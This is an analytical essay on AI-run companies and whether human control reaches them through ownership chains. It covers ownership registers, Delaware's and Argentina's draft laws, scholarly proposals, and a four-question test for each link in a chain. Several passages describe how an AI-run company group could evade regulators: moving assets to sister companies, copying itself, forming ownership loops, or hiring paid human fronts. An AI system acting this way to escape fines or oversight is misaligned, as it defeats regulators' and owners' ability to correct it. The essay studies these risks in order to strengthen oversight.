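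Public access also varies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2022 that giving the public access to beneficial-ownership registers interfered too much with owners' privacy and the protection of their personal data. In response, several countries closed their registers to the public. A 2024 directive requires EU members to give access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering. The British register remains open to everyone, so an outsider can trace Ana's companies there without giving a reason.

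### What the United States stopped collecting

In the United States, even the authorities have lost most of the ownership information they were beginning to collect. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, required companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned or controlled them. A beneficial owner was anyone with at least 25% of the ownership interests or with substantial control over the company. Under FinCEN's original rule, senior officers had substantial control, so Greta would have counted as a beneficial owner in her own right rather than only as a fallback.

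Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes how briefly the requirement lasted for American companies. Reporting began in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies. Court orders suspended and restored the requirement the following winter. In March 2025, the Treasury said it would not enforce it against American companies or citizens, and later that month FinCEN exempted them through an interim rule. A federal appeals court upheld the act in December 2025, but the exemption remained because it was FinCEN's own decision.

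On 11 August 2026, FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already submitted. Foreign companies registered to do business in an American state must still file reports unless another exemption applies, but they need to list only their non-American owners. A foreign company owned entirely by Americans therefore files a report that lists no owners.

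Banks still have to identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts. They must also record one individual with significant responsibility for managing the company, whether or not anyone owns 25% of it. Since February 2026, FinCEN has required them to do this only when a company opens its first account with the bank, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier answers, or when the bank's own risk assessment calls for it. The answers stay in the bank's files. If Cedar were a Delaware company, an investigator who knew which bank to ask might learn more about its owners from that bank than from any government register.

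## Legal forms for AI-run companies and the humans they require

Cedar's register entry ended up listing no human by accident, because nobody controlled the company and its last executive left. A founder could also try to create such a company on purpose. Lawmakers and scholars have recently drafted several legal forms for AI-run companies. Most of these forms require a human, but they differ on whether that person must own the company, represent it or be able to stop it.

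### A company that nobody owns

In 2016, the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing law already allows software to run a company with no human owner. As Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, summarizes the argument, the rules for forming a limited liability company (LLC) don't explicitly require a human to act for it. An LLC is a flexible American form whose owners, called members, write most of its rules themselves in an operating agreement. The technique has three steps:

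1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software determines.
3. The person leaves, and the company has no members.

The software never gains legal rights, but the company can own property, sign contracts and sue, and the software's output determines when it does. Anyone tracing the company's ownership would find no shareholders and no votes.

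The third step is the most doubtful. Delaware's ordinary LLC law, for example, dissolves a company that has no members unless a new one joins, normally within 90 days. The technique therefore needs a state that lets the operating agreement override such a rule, and a judge there might still refuse to read the law that way. Two LLCs could try to avoid the problem by becoming each other's only member, creating an ownership loop with no outside owner. But an American bank would still want to record an individual with significant responsibility for managing the company, and the company would have no such person.

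In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki took seriously the possibility of AI-run companies with no human in control, and he wanted governments to prevent them. He expected such companies to do best in crime and other antisocial business, where having no human for the police to arrest is an advantage. He also thought a ban would be hard to enforce, because governments often don't know who controls the companies they charter and a company can move to a more permissive jurisdiction.

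Brensing thinks that ownership registers have partly addressed these concerns, citing the American Corporate Transparency Act as one example. That example is now much weaker, because FinCEN permanently exempted American companies in August 2026. An American LLC with no members would not have to tell FinCEN that it had none.

### Delaware puts an entity in between

The Delaware General Assembly's June 2026 draft rules out a company with no members, like Bayern's. An artificial intelligence company (AIC) must have exactly one member. It dissolves if it has none, and the operating agreement can't change this. Because the draft has an AI agent manage the business, the obvious place to look for a human is among the owners.

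During the draft's trial program, Ana could own an AIC only through a company such as Alder. Chapter 80, which sets up the program, requires the member to be an approved applicant. Only an entity organized under Delaware law can apply, and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. Under Chapter 81, which creates the AIC, the member could be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, but Chapter 80 takes precedence.

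The extra layer weakens the connection to a living person. If Ana could own an AIC directly, her membership would end automatically when she died or a court found she could no longer perform a member's duties. The AIC would then have no member and would dissolve. If Alder is the member, Ana's death does not affect the AIC, because Alder still exists.

The member's legal form also matters. A Delaware corporation must have human directors, so if Alder is a corporation, at least one person has a legal duty to oversee it. Delaware's LLC law has no such requirement, and an ordinary LLC could hand most of its decisions to software. A nonprofit corporation with no shareholders could also qualify as a member, and the ownership chain would then end at an entity that nobody owns.

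One AIC may not be the member of another. This prevents the simplest chain of AI-run companies, but the draft does not address indirect ownership. An AIC could own an ordinary LLC that is the member of a second AIC. Unless its statement of purpose rules this out, an AIC could also buy the LLC that is its own member, and the two would then own each other. The committee that runs the trial might notice such a structure in an application. If the purchase happened later, the AIC's public filing would not need to change, because the same LLC would still be its member.

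The public filing, called a certificate of formation, contains very little about ownership. It names the AIC, its member, and the registered agent who accepts legal papers for it, gives the registered office and the company's purpose, and states that an AI agent manages the business. The draft forbids any other information. The member might be an LLC, in which case the filing might name no human, and Delaware doesn't publish the names of an LLC's members. Applicants have to tell the committee about their key personnel and any criminal convictions, but these records aren't public.

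The draft does require each member to have a human "member representative" who can act on its behalf, and the AIC must give this person's name and contact details to the registered agent. The representative accepts the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts, which makes it easier to deliver legal papers or demand answers. But the representative doesn't need to own anything, hold an office in the member or understand the AI agent.

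The member chooses the AI agent and can change its structure, abilities and training. It can also read all the AIC's records and dissolve the company at any time. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must name a replacement within 30 days and run the business itself in the meantime. Applicants for the trial must also swear that they have the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent. A human who controlled the member entity could use all these powers, but the draft doesn't require that a human control it.

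Liability is also hard to trace to a human. The member doesn't have to pay for harm done by an AIC that had adequate capital at the time, unless the member used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or let it operate outside its stated purpose when the member knew or should have known it was doing so. If the member does have to pay, its own owners usually have limited liability too. A victim who wants compensation from Ana may therefore have to overcome the limited liability of two companies.

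The draft relies more on the state than on any named person. Delaware's Secretary of State, or a designee, could dissolve an AIC during the trial on reasonable grounds to believe that its member was breaking the law or harming the public. An AIC could deal only with other entities, so it couldn't sell directly to consumers. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reported in early December that the draft had cleared a legislative subcommittee. It would need approval from three-fifths of the members of each house to become law.

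### Argentina's human signature

In *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July that President Javier Milei's government had sent Congress a bill for companies with no person in charge. The government's May draft, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional), would replace the country's general companies law and contains two relevant legal forms.

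The first is the "automated company", a label that any type of company could adopt. To qualify, it must conduct its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, and need no employees or other human labour for its ordinary operations. Its name must include the word "Automatizada", and it pays from its own assets for harm that its systems cause. The article adds no human requirement, so any such requirement has to come from the rules for the type of company. Those rules still require one or more "persons" as members, but a company is also a legal person. Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, notes that one single-member company could own another. The draft would therefore allow a chain of single-member companies, with any human owner several layers up.

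The second form is the decentralized autonomous operating company, or DAO, which runs wholly or partly on a protocol, a set of technical and governance rules. Under the draft, it has two roles that appear to be human safeguards.

One such role is the legal representative. Under the draft, one or more humans *may* hold this position in a simplified share company and *must* hold it in a DAO. The representative signs whatever a human must sign, and the public registry records their name. But they are liable only for harm caused by deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or violation of the law, the company's rules or the instructions of its competent body. A representative could therefore be liable for disobeying instructions, even if they came from software. Fossaceca's *Algocracia y DAO* advises that compliance measures would help the representative avoid liability.

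The other role is the promoter, who signs the founding document and sets the company up. Stanciuc describes a human promoter who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The May draft limits this liability to the obligations needed to form and register the DAO, and releases the promoter from them once registration is complete. Someone harmed by the DAO a year later therefore could not rely on it. The draft also uses "person" for the promoter but "human persons" for the representative, so on that wording a company could be the promoter.

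The DAO's ownership rules are stricter. Its protocol must allow only identified members to acquire a stake and must keep each stake linked to its holder's identity. If a protocol change removes this mechanism, the DAO dissolves automatically when the change is registered. The DAO must also have a technical means of answering official requests about beneficial owners. A DAO could therefore have better ownership records than an ordinary company, although an identified member might itself be a company.

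### A rival bill wants someone to answer

Marcela Pagano, a member of Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, wrote a competing bill after the government had sent its own to Congress. Her *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* also gives automated companies legal personality and limited liability, but it requires every company to have at least one responsible human who lives in Argentina.

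For an automated company, this person is a compliance officer who answers for the lawful operation of the AI system and for the company's obligations to consumers, workers and the tax authorities. If the position stays empty for more than 30 days, the company loses its limited liability for obligations that arose during the vacancy. The administrators, and any members who agreed to or tolerated the vacancy, must pay those obligations themselves. Limited liability returns once the company appoints someone, but not for the obligations that arose during the vacancy.

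This penalty is clever because it falls on the people who can fill the vacancy. It might fail if the only member is a company with no money. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring disclosure of every human who holds more than 10% of the capital or votes, directly or indirectly, or who has effective control by any means. Business groups must register their whole control structure and the human at its head. If indirect stakes were calculated by multiplying the stakes along the chain, Ana's 18% of Birch would exceed the 10% threshold but her 7.2% of Cedar would not, although she might still count as having effective control of Cedar.

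All automated companies would have to keep records that let the authorities reconstruct important automated decisions, and larger ones would also need liability insurance. If a company voluntarily registered its critical AI systems, its compliance officer would be presumed to have acted diligently. Courts could hold owners and controllers directly liable if they hid who owned the company or abused AI to harm others.

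The bill gives the compliance officer many duties but no explicit power over the AI system, such as the power to turn it off, change its instructions or veto a contract. A sensible officer would demand these powers before accepting the job, because the officer is personally liable, but the company could choose someone who doesn't ask for them.

### Three proposals from scholars

Scholars of AI-run companies mostly agree on one difficulty, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) puts as "you cannot put an AI system in jail." The usual solution is to connect everything an AI system does to a legal person, and through that person to a human, but proposals differ on what the connection consists of.

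Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. It would work as follows:

1. The A-corp receives a secure digital certificate that identifies it.
2. Its human owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can then do anything the law allows the company to do.
3. The manager gives other AI systems narrower permissions, such as authority to buy computing power.
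4. Every action on the company's behalf must carry the certificate. Without it, the law treats the company as having done nothing.

An investigator could start with a contract, identify the A-corp from its certificate and then find the owners. Arbel and colleagues call this connection between an AI system's action and a human "thin" identity. The owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The certificate wouldn't show that an owner knew of the contract, and Arbel and colleagues don't expect that owners usually would, because people delegate to AI agents to avoid reviewing each decision.

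Arbel and colleagues therefore also want the law to influence AI systems directly, by fining the A-corps that the systems run. This works only if the fine affects the system that misbehaved. Software can copy itself, split up and merge, so it is hard to say where one agent ends and another begins. They call a solution to this problem "thick" identity, and expect it to emerge by itself. AI systems need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would own both. An AI manager that shared its permissions with a system that had different goals could lose everything, so it would choose its subordinates carefully. A-corps with careless managers would run out of money. The survivors would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and would obey the law when breaking it cost more than it gained.

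That prediction may be right in the long run, but a badly organized A-corp could do considerable harm before it failed. The prediction also assumes that an AI system can't keep its resources beyond the reach of fines.

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute think this assumption is unsafe. In a paper that Markovic describes, they call companies run by AI "machine corporations" and imagine thousands registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in America or Europe. In their scenario, when a regulator acts against one, the group files court challenges, moves assets to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them. Hoel and Aguirre think a jurisdiction should charter a company, or let it do business there, only if an identifiable person really controls it and answers for its conduct. They would add a national registry that links each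 AI agent to a human supervisor, and a ban on AI reasoning that people can't read. Without the ban, prosecutors might have to establish a company's intentions from millions of unreadable documents.

Brensing proposes that an AI system act through a limited-purpose operating company under a holding company that a natural person controls. The holding company would keep formal liability, a veto and the authority to shut the system down. Brensing is developing a pilot with limited companies in the European Union, and considers company law in Cyprus, Malta and Ireland suitably flexible.

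The arrangement resembles Delaware's, with an ordinary company above one that AI runs. The main difference is that Brensing requires a human to control the top company. The extra layer is meant to hold the legal powers over the AI system in one place, so that people know whose veto counts.

### Is it enough to punish the company?

Arbel and colleagues disagree with Hoel and Aguirre partly about fines. Suppose an AI-run company could make $1 million by breaking a rule, with a 10% chance of a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so the company would profit on average by breaking the rule. Hoel and Aguirre point out that human managers would make the same calculation but would also have to consider prison. Arbel and colleagues could answer that the fine is too low, and that any fine above $10 million would deter the company.

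This answer works only if the company can pay the fine. If it has $2 million, a $50 million fine costs it no more than a $2 million one, and its expected loss is $200,000. A group of companies that can move assets freely will keep as little as possible in the company that takes the risk. Minimum capital, as in Delaware's draft, or compulsory insurance, as in Pagano's bill, would help. So would the A-corp's ownership records, since they would show that a thousand sister companies had the same owner. A court could then pursue the owner or the whole group, as long as the owner was real.

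*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that an AI-run company already has an off-switch, because states create companies and can dissolve them. This is legally correct, but dissolving a company doesn't delete the software that ran it. If a copy already manages a sister company, the business can continue the next day under another name.

Arbel and colleagues have a stronger objection to the demand for real human control. An AI system may make thousands of decisions that no human thinks of, let alone approves. If the law required a human to control all of them, the company would lose most of the benefit of using AI, but under a weaker requirement, the human's responsibility could become a formality. Brensing similarly argues that once a system pursues goals autonomously, the responsibility of its developer or owner becomes detached from the actual decisions.

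Hoel and Aguirre could reply that real control doesn't require approving every decision. A shareholder with 60% of the votes controls an ordinary company without reading its invoices, because the shareholder can replace the people who run it. The equivalent in an AI-run company would be a human who can find out what the system is doing and stop or replace it. Brensing's veto and shutdown powers are of this kind. But Brensing's own argument applies to them too, since a veto is useful only to someone who can tell when to use it.

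In 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised another objection to giving AI systems any legal personality. They feared that firms would use it as a liability shield, blaming the AI entity for decisions that benefited the humans behind it. Brensing accepts that a badly designed form would have this effect. The response is that the holding company remains liable, and that courts can disregard a company that someone uses to avoid legal obligations. But courts do this sparingly, and a holding company can be as short of money as an operating company. The rule in Pagano's bill, which suspends limited liability when nobody fills the responsible position, is easier to apply because it doesn't require a court to decide why someone set up the company.

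The table shows which human each form or proposal requires.

| Form or proposal | Human required | What this person can or must do | Must this person own or control anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern's LLC | None after the founder leaves | – | – |
| Delaware's AIC, during the trial | Member representative | Act for the member and accept the courts' jurisdiction | No |
| Argentine government's DAO | Legal representative | Perform acts that need a human | No |
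| Pagano's automated company | Compliance officer | Answer for the AI system's lawful operation | No |
| A-corp | Owner | Choose the first AI manager, and answer for preventable harm | Yes, own the company |
| Hoel and Aguirre's rule | Accountable human | Exercise real control and take responsibility | Yes, real control |
| Brensing's holding company | Person in control of it | Use its veto and shutdown powers | Yes, control the holding company |

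### Hiring a human

Hoel and Aguirre admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from accepting money to act as the accountable human. Every form in the table that requires a human has this problem to some degree.

Suppose an AI-run company needs someone to take personal responsibility for a business that has a 5% chance each year of losing a $10 million lawsuit. A person with enough money to pay would want at least $500,000 a year to cover the risk. Hugo has only $20,000 in savings and can't lose more than that, so $1,000 a year covers his expected loss, and the company will hire him. Raising the liability of the accountable person doesn't help, because Hugo can't pay the larger amount either.

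Prison would deter Hugo more, since he has as much freedom to lose as a rich person. But serious crimes usually require some knowledge or fault, and a hired human can deliberately stay ignorant. Lawmakers could instead make it a crime to accept the position without the power to do the job. They would then have to define that power, which Hoel and Aguirre's phrase "real control" doesn't do by itself.

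Markovic notes that California law has barred a related defense since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. This helps a victim who can find such a defendant, but it doesn't give Hugo any more money to pay damages. If he only signed forms, he may not have used the system at all.

Hiring a representative is easier than hiring an owner. If Hugo is the legal representative of an Argentine DAO, he can sign documents and resign, but he can't take the company's money. If he is the sole owner of an A-corp, he can in principle replace its AI manager, cancel its certificate and pay himself whatever cash the company can lawfully distribute. Whoever hired him has to prevent this, perhaps with a proxy over his votes and an option to buy his shares for a dollar. Foreign investors use similar contracts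 to control Chinese operating companies through their registered owners, and those owners sometimes break them. A law could make hired owners riskier by making such contracts unenforceable when an AI-run company is involved, since nobody could then be sure that Hugo would stay obedient once the company had something worth taking.

The Argentine government's draft goes some way towards this. It bans hidden members, apparent members and people who lend their names to others, and makes them liable without limit for what the company can't pay. But the ban doesn't apply to a hired representative, who isn't a member.

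Laws against nominees, such as Britain's, also assume that there is a person behind the nominee. That assumption holds if a human hired Hugo as a front. If the AI manager hired him with the company's money, an investigator could trace his pay and his voting instructions, but both would lead back to the company he is supposed to own.

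## Testing whether human control passes through a chain that AI helps run

Paid fronts like Hugo hide that no human is in charge. But even if every owner in a chain is genuine and the person at the top is eager to run the company at the bottom, her decisions may never reach it.

Human control can therefore fail because a chain has no human at the top, or because the decisions of the human at the top don't reach the bottom. Tracing shares can reveal the first failure, since the search ends at a loop like Dana's or a company without members, but it can't reveal the second, since every tracing method starts from a list of who holds which stakes. If Birch lets an AI agent vote its Cedar shares, Birch still holds 40% of Cedar, so the list and the result stay the same. Even if Cedar replaced all its managers with software, the weakest-link rule would still give Ana 30% of the control.

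Owners have always had trouble getting human managers to obey them, but even when a manager ignored the shareholders, a human still controlled the company. Chesterman (2026) relies on this in *From Slaves to Synths?* when he contrasts companies with AI systems. Companies are groups of humans, he writes, and "their decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders." That is true of nearly all companies today, but only because humans hold the jobs in them.

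### Owners who keep the profits but not the control

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose control of the economy without any AI system trying to seize power. They expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at choosing investments, managing supply chains and allocating resources. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't, so owners would hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up.

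In the milder version of this scenario, people stay rich. They may own shares in thriving companies and collect the profits while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. These owners would have a large claim on the profits but little control, which is the reverse of Ana's position at Cedar. Share registers would not show how little control they had.

This is a forecast, and it depends on AI managers becoming so good that owners can't do without them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has been fast since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, but the companies that AI agents openly run are still small and mostly experimental.

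To detect the problem, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. There appears to be no published measure of human control over AI-run companies. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the research organization RAND, comes closest. It studies the smallest groups that can settle a decision, and proposes tracking the size, membership and distribution of these groups. Moon and Boudreaux argue that AI can weaken human control by leaving fewer humans in decision-making roles, by gaining decision-making power of its own, or by shaping which options reach the humans who decide.

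Other measures cover something different. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, aims to compare how much power different groups have to shape the AI industry itself. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses figures such as AI investment and the number of firms that use AI, and leaves what it can't yet measure to future data.

Figures for AI use are easier to collect, but they can be misleading. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of people who use AI to write all their code but haven't necessarily lost any power that matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. An agent leads a task if it completes most of it from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve.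 In one project, agents designed every experiment and humans only set the direction. A measure based on AI's share of the work would have risen more than 26-fold in those six months, even though humans still made the decisions with the most serious consequences, such as whether to release a model.

### Four questions for each link

A more direct test is to follow a decision down the chain. Suppose Birch's board has an AI agent vote its Cedar shares, and Ines, Birch's finance director, is responsible for the agent. Cedar's board, which Jonas chairs, has replaced Greta with another agent that manages the whole business. We can ask four questions about each link:

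1. Can a named human appoint and remove the decision-maker?
2. Can that human see what the decision-maker does?
3. Can that human overrule it in time?
4. Has anyone ever done so?

The table gives some made-up answers for Ana's chain.

| Link | Appoint and remove? | See? | Overrule in time? | Has anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to Alder's board | Yes, with 60% of the votes | Yes | Yes | Yes, Ana replaced a director last year |
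| Alder's board to Birch's board | Yes, if few small investors vote | Yes | Only at a shareholder meeting | No |
| Birch's board to its vote at Cedar | Yes, Ines can replace the agent | Only after the meeting | No | No |
| Cedar's board to Cedar's business | Yes, Jonas and his colleagues can replace the agent | Through a monthly summary that the agent writes | Only for contracts above $1 million, which wait two days | Once |

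Now Ana wants Cedar to drop a supplier she distrusts. Alder's and Birch's boards agree, but Cedar's board ignores the request. Birch could respond by voting against Cedar's directors, but its voting agent follows a policy, which Ines approved a year ago, of supporting the directors of any company with above-average profits. Cedar's profits are above average, so the agent votes to re-elect its directors, and Ines finds out afterwards. Cedar keeps the supplier, even though everyone above it is human and they all agreed to drop it.

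A named human can remove the decision-maker at every link, so a test that covered only appointment would miss the problem. The problem doesn't really come from using AI, since a human clerk with the same policy would have cast the same vote. Ines could solve it by telling the agent to consult her before it votes on directors.

What counts as "in time" depends on the decision. Birch can usually change its vote until the meeting, but if it misses that chance, it may have to wait a year for the next election. Cedar's agent can sign a contract in seconds, while the board might meet four times a year. Stopping an agent can also take much longer than noticing a problem. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a person was reviewing an agent's behaviour within about 18 minutes, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

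The question about past use helps distinguish a working power from a formality. If Ines has approved 500 votes in a row, the agent may be excellent or she may have stopped reading. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending the human some examples they ought to reject and seeing whether they do. Pistillo and colleagues similarly propose that AI companies list the decisions they reserve for humans and report how often those humans override deliberately flawed proposals. Birch could add a few votes that plainly break its own policy to the list Ines is asked to approve. A commenter on the essay warns that such tests mostly catch the failures people expect. They can miss an overseer who notices a real problem but keeps quiet for fear of liability, or who acts too late.

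### The shop that fired someone

Human control over Andon Market is stronger than the headlines suggest. The shop's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, gave their AI agent, Luna, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* described the founders as free to sit back and observe.

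In August 2026, several outlets reported that Luna had fired a worker for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had forgotten the policy it had written itself, as Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026) divides a company's actions into a trigger, a decision, its execution and an optional control step. The details in MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* fit this scheme well:

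- **Trigger:** Andon Labs, the startup that runs the shop, asked Luna to compare the worker's attendance with the shop's policies.
- **Decision:** Luna suggested a formal warning. After further guidance from Andon Labs, it recommended dismissal.
- **Control:** Human staff checked the legal and ethical implications.
- **Execution:** Human staff carried out the dismissal.

Humans took part in every step, and they may have made the decision to dismiss, since their guidance came between the warning and the dismissal. Andon Labs can presumably replace Luna whenever it likes, clearly sees what Luna does, and stepped in before the decision took effect. On this evidence, human control reaches the shop.

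But two founders can easily supervise a shop they opened to watch. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except to market the startup. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a September report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. Owners give up little when they overrule a manager who loses money. The pressure that Kulveit and colleagues worry about would begin only if Luna did much better than a human manager, so we can't learn from this shop how owners would respond to it.

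Andon Labs also runs cafés. According to Fortune (2026), each business has a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with other agents under it for purchasing, logistics and customer messages. This structure has more links below the top manager, and human decisions could get lost there too.

### An AI system on a state fund's board

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, owns stakes in some of the country's largest companies, and the government is the fund's only shareholder. In September 2025, an AI system called SKAI became a member of the fund's board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) calls it a "digital independent member" with voting rights, while *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft stock-market document from Hong Kong, describes it as an additional member "on a pilot basis".

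SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings for which it was eligible in 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The board decides by simple majority, and at the end of that year it had seven human members besides SKAI. If everyone votes and the chair can't break ties, a proposal needs five of the eight votes. When four humans are in favour and three are against, SKAI's vote decides, so it could block a proposal that a narrow majority of the humans wanted. When only three humans are in favour, SKAI's vote brings the total to four, so it couldn't pass a proposal that most of them opposed.

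SKAI's vote became more powerful for a month in 2026. On 25 March, Yerbolat Dossayev lost his seat on the board because the president had dismissed him from his government post. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* shows that the next presidential aide joined on 24 April. Between those dates, the board had six humans and SKAI, so four votes were enough to pass a proposal. If the humans had split three to three, SKAI could have passed or blocked it. In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, the smallest number of humans in a group that could pass a proposal fell from four to three. This arithmetic isn't evidence that such a vote took place, but it shows that an empty seat can matter as much as the decision to give an AI system a vote.

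The government can appoint the fund's directors and end their terms early, and Dossayev's case shows that it does so with human directors. It could presumably remove SKAI too. It is less clear who decides how SKAI votes. The fund runs the system on its own infrastructure, so the people who maintain it probably answer to the managers whom the board supervises. If those managers can change SKAI's instructions, they have some influence over a vote on their own performance. Publishing the names of the people who can change the instructions would help settle this.

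An AI system may also influence the board without voting. In 2025 the fund used AI to analyse information for the board and prepare recommendations, and the board held 16 of its 21 meetings in absentia. Members who vote from written papers depend heavily on the person or system that prepares those papers. Moon and Boudreaux describe this kind of influence over options, which could easily matter more than having one vote in eight.

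Samruk-Kazyna in turn owns Kazakhstan's national railway company and has approved all nine of its directors. An ownership search starting at the railway would correctly lead through the fund to the government, but it would not reveal that an AI system votes on the fund's board.

### Votes that software recommends

AI could also enter a chain through asset managers, because they vote shares in thousands of companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that, in the United States, JPMorgan's asset management business would stop using proxy advisers, the outside firms that recommend how to vote. Instead, JPMorgan's own AI platform would analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and advise the portfolio managers.

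The portfolio managers keep the formal decision, but they may not have time to make it. If each meeting has ten proposals, 3,000 meetings produce 30,000 votes. Twenty people who did nothing else for 60 working days would each have to decide 25 votes a day. They could study the important contests, but they would probably accept most of the other recommendations unread.

The same was true when the recommendations came from proxy advisers, so the switch to AI may not have reduced human control much. It may even have increased human control, if the asset manager now writes the policy it used to buy. To find out, we would need to know how many recommendations the portfolio managers reverse, and whether they do so in votes close enough for a reversal to change the result.

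### Putting a number on a chain

To compare many companies, a researcher would have to use the answers for each link to give it a score, then combine the scores. There is no established way to do this, so the figures below are only an illustration. Here, a link's score is the fraction of decisions from above that take effect below in time, so a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten do.

If all ten links in a chain score 0.9, the weakest-link rule gives the whole chain 0.9, while multiplying the scores gives 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Either answer can be right, depending on which decisions get lost.

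The weakest-link rule is right if every link loses the same decisions. For example, if each of the ten agents refuses all instructions that would break a contract and passes on the rest, an instruction that gets past one agent gets past all ten. Abeltino and colleagues describe a network measure that applies the same logic to flows, where the capacity of a path depends on its weakest tie. A narrow section of pipe limits the flow, but nine more of the same width don't reduce it further.

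Multiplication is right if the losses are unrelated, as they might be if each link misunderstood one instruction in ten at random. Then 90% of decisions survive one link, 81% survive two and 35% survive all ten. An even worse case is possible, in which each link blocks a different tenth of the decisions and nothing reaches the bottom. In general, if the scores of *n* links are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the fraction that gets through is

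- at most the smallest score, and
- at least *s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ − (*n* − 1), or zero if that is negative.

The true figure for a chain of ten links that each score 0.9 could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. The table shows the rules applied to this chain and to Ana's, whose four links might score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7.

| Rule | Ten links at 0.9 | Ana's chain | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest score | 0.90 | 0.30 | Weaker links lose everything that stronger ones lose |
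| Product | 0.35 | 0.11 | Losses at different links are unrelated |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | Losses overlap as little as possible |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.63 | A strong link makes up for a weak one |

The average is a poor choice. If Birch's voting agent ignored every instruction, none of Ana's decisions would reach Cedar through this chain, but the average would still be 0.55.

Multiplication makes more sense here than it did for votes, because these scores measure whether instructions arrive, and some instructions can be lost at each level even if nobody's authority is in doubt.

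Testing the whole chain at once would be better because it avoids the choice. Ana could ask for something harmless, such as an extra figure in Cedar's next quarterly report, and record whether it appears and how long it takes. She would learn more about her control from twenty such requests than from any formula, though people may carry out a harmless request more willingly than an expensive one.

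### Adding up the companies

An economy-wide indicator could average the scores of individual companies, weighted by their value. If company *i* is worth *v*ᵢ and its chain scores *h*ᵢ, the indicator is

*H* = Σ *v*ᵢ*h*ᵢ / Σ *v*ᵢ.

Imagine an economy with three companies.

| Company | Value | Links at 0.9 | Smallest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | $800 million | 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
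| Medium-sized company | $150 million | 2 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Shop that its owner runs | $50 million | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Whole economy** | **$1,000 million** | | **0.91** | **0.45** |

Humans control 91% of this economy under one rule and 45% under the other, although the facts about each company are the same. Anyone who publishes such an indicator should therefore give both figures. The result also depends on how the companies are weighted. If all three counted equally, the product rule would give 72%, because the shop would count as much as the group.

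The values must also leave out shares in other companies. Suppose Cedar is worth $100 million and Birch is worth $50 million, of which $40 million is its stake in Cedar. Adding the two gives $150 million, but the businesses themselves are worth only $110 million. Birch should count as $10 million. (The totals for network control had a similar problem with double counting.)

Nobody could calculate this indicator today because companies don't publish the answers to the four questions. A regulator could start with the largest companies, since they make up most of the value, and report the companies it couldn't score as a separate category. Assuming that humans controlled all the unscored companies would repeat the mistake of researchers who classified unlisted owners as families.

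### One model managing many companies

Suppose Ben owns Cedar's main rival, Fir, and has an AI agent manage Fir for him. Fir's agent and Cedar's agent run on the same developer's model. Ben and Ana have never met, and neither company owns shares in the other. Yet an update by the developer could change how both companies set prices, choose suppliers and hire staff.

No ownership register shows this link, because the developer has no shares, votes or board seats in either company. The four questions might not reveal it either. Jonas can remove Cedar's agent and Ben can remove Fir's, so each chain may look sound by itself. The link appears only when someone compares which model each company uses.

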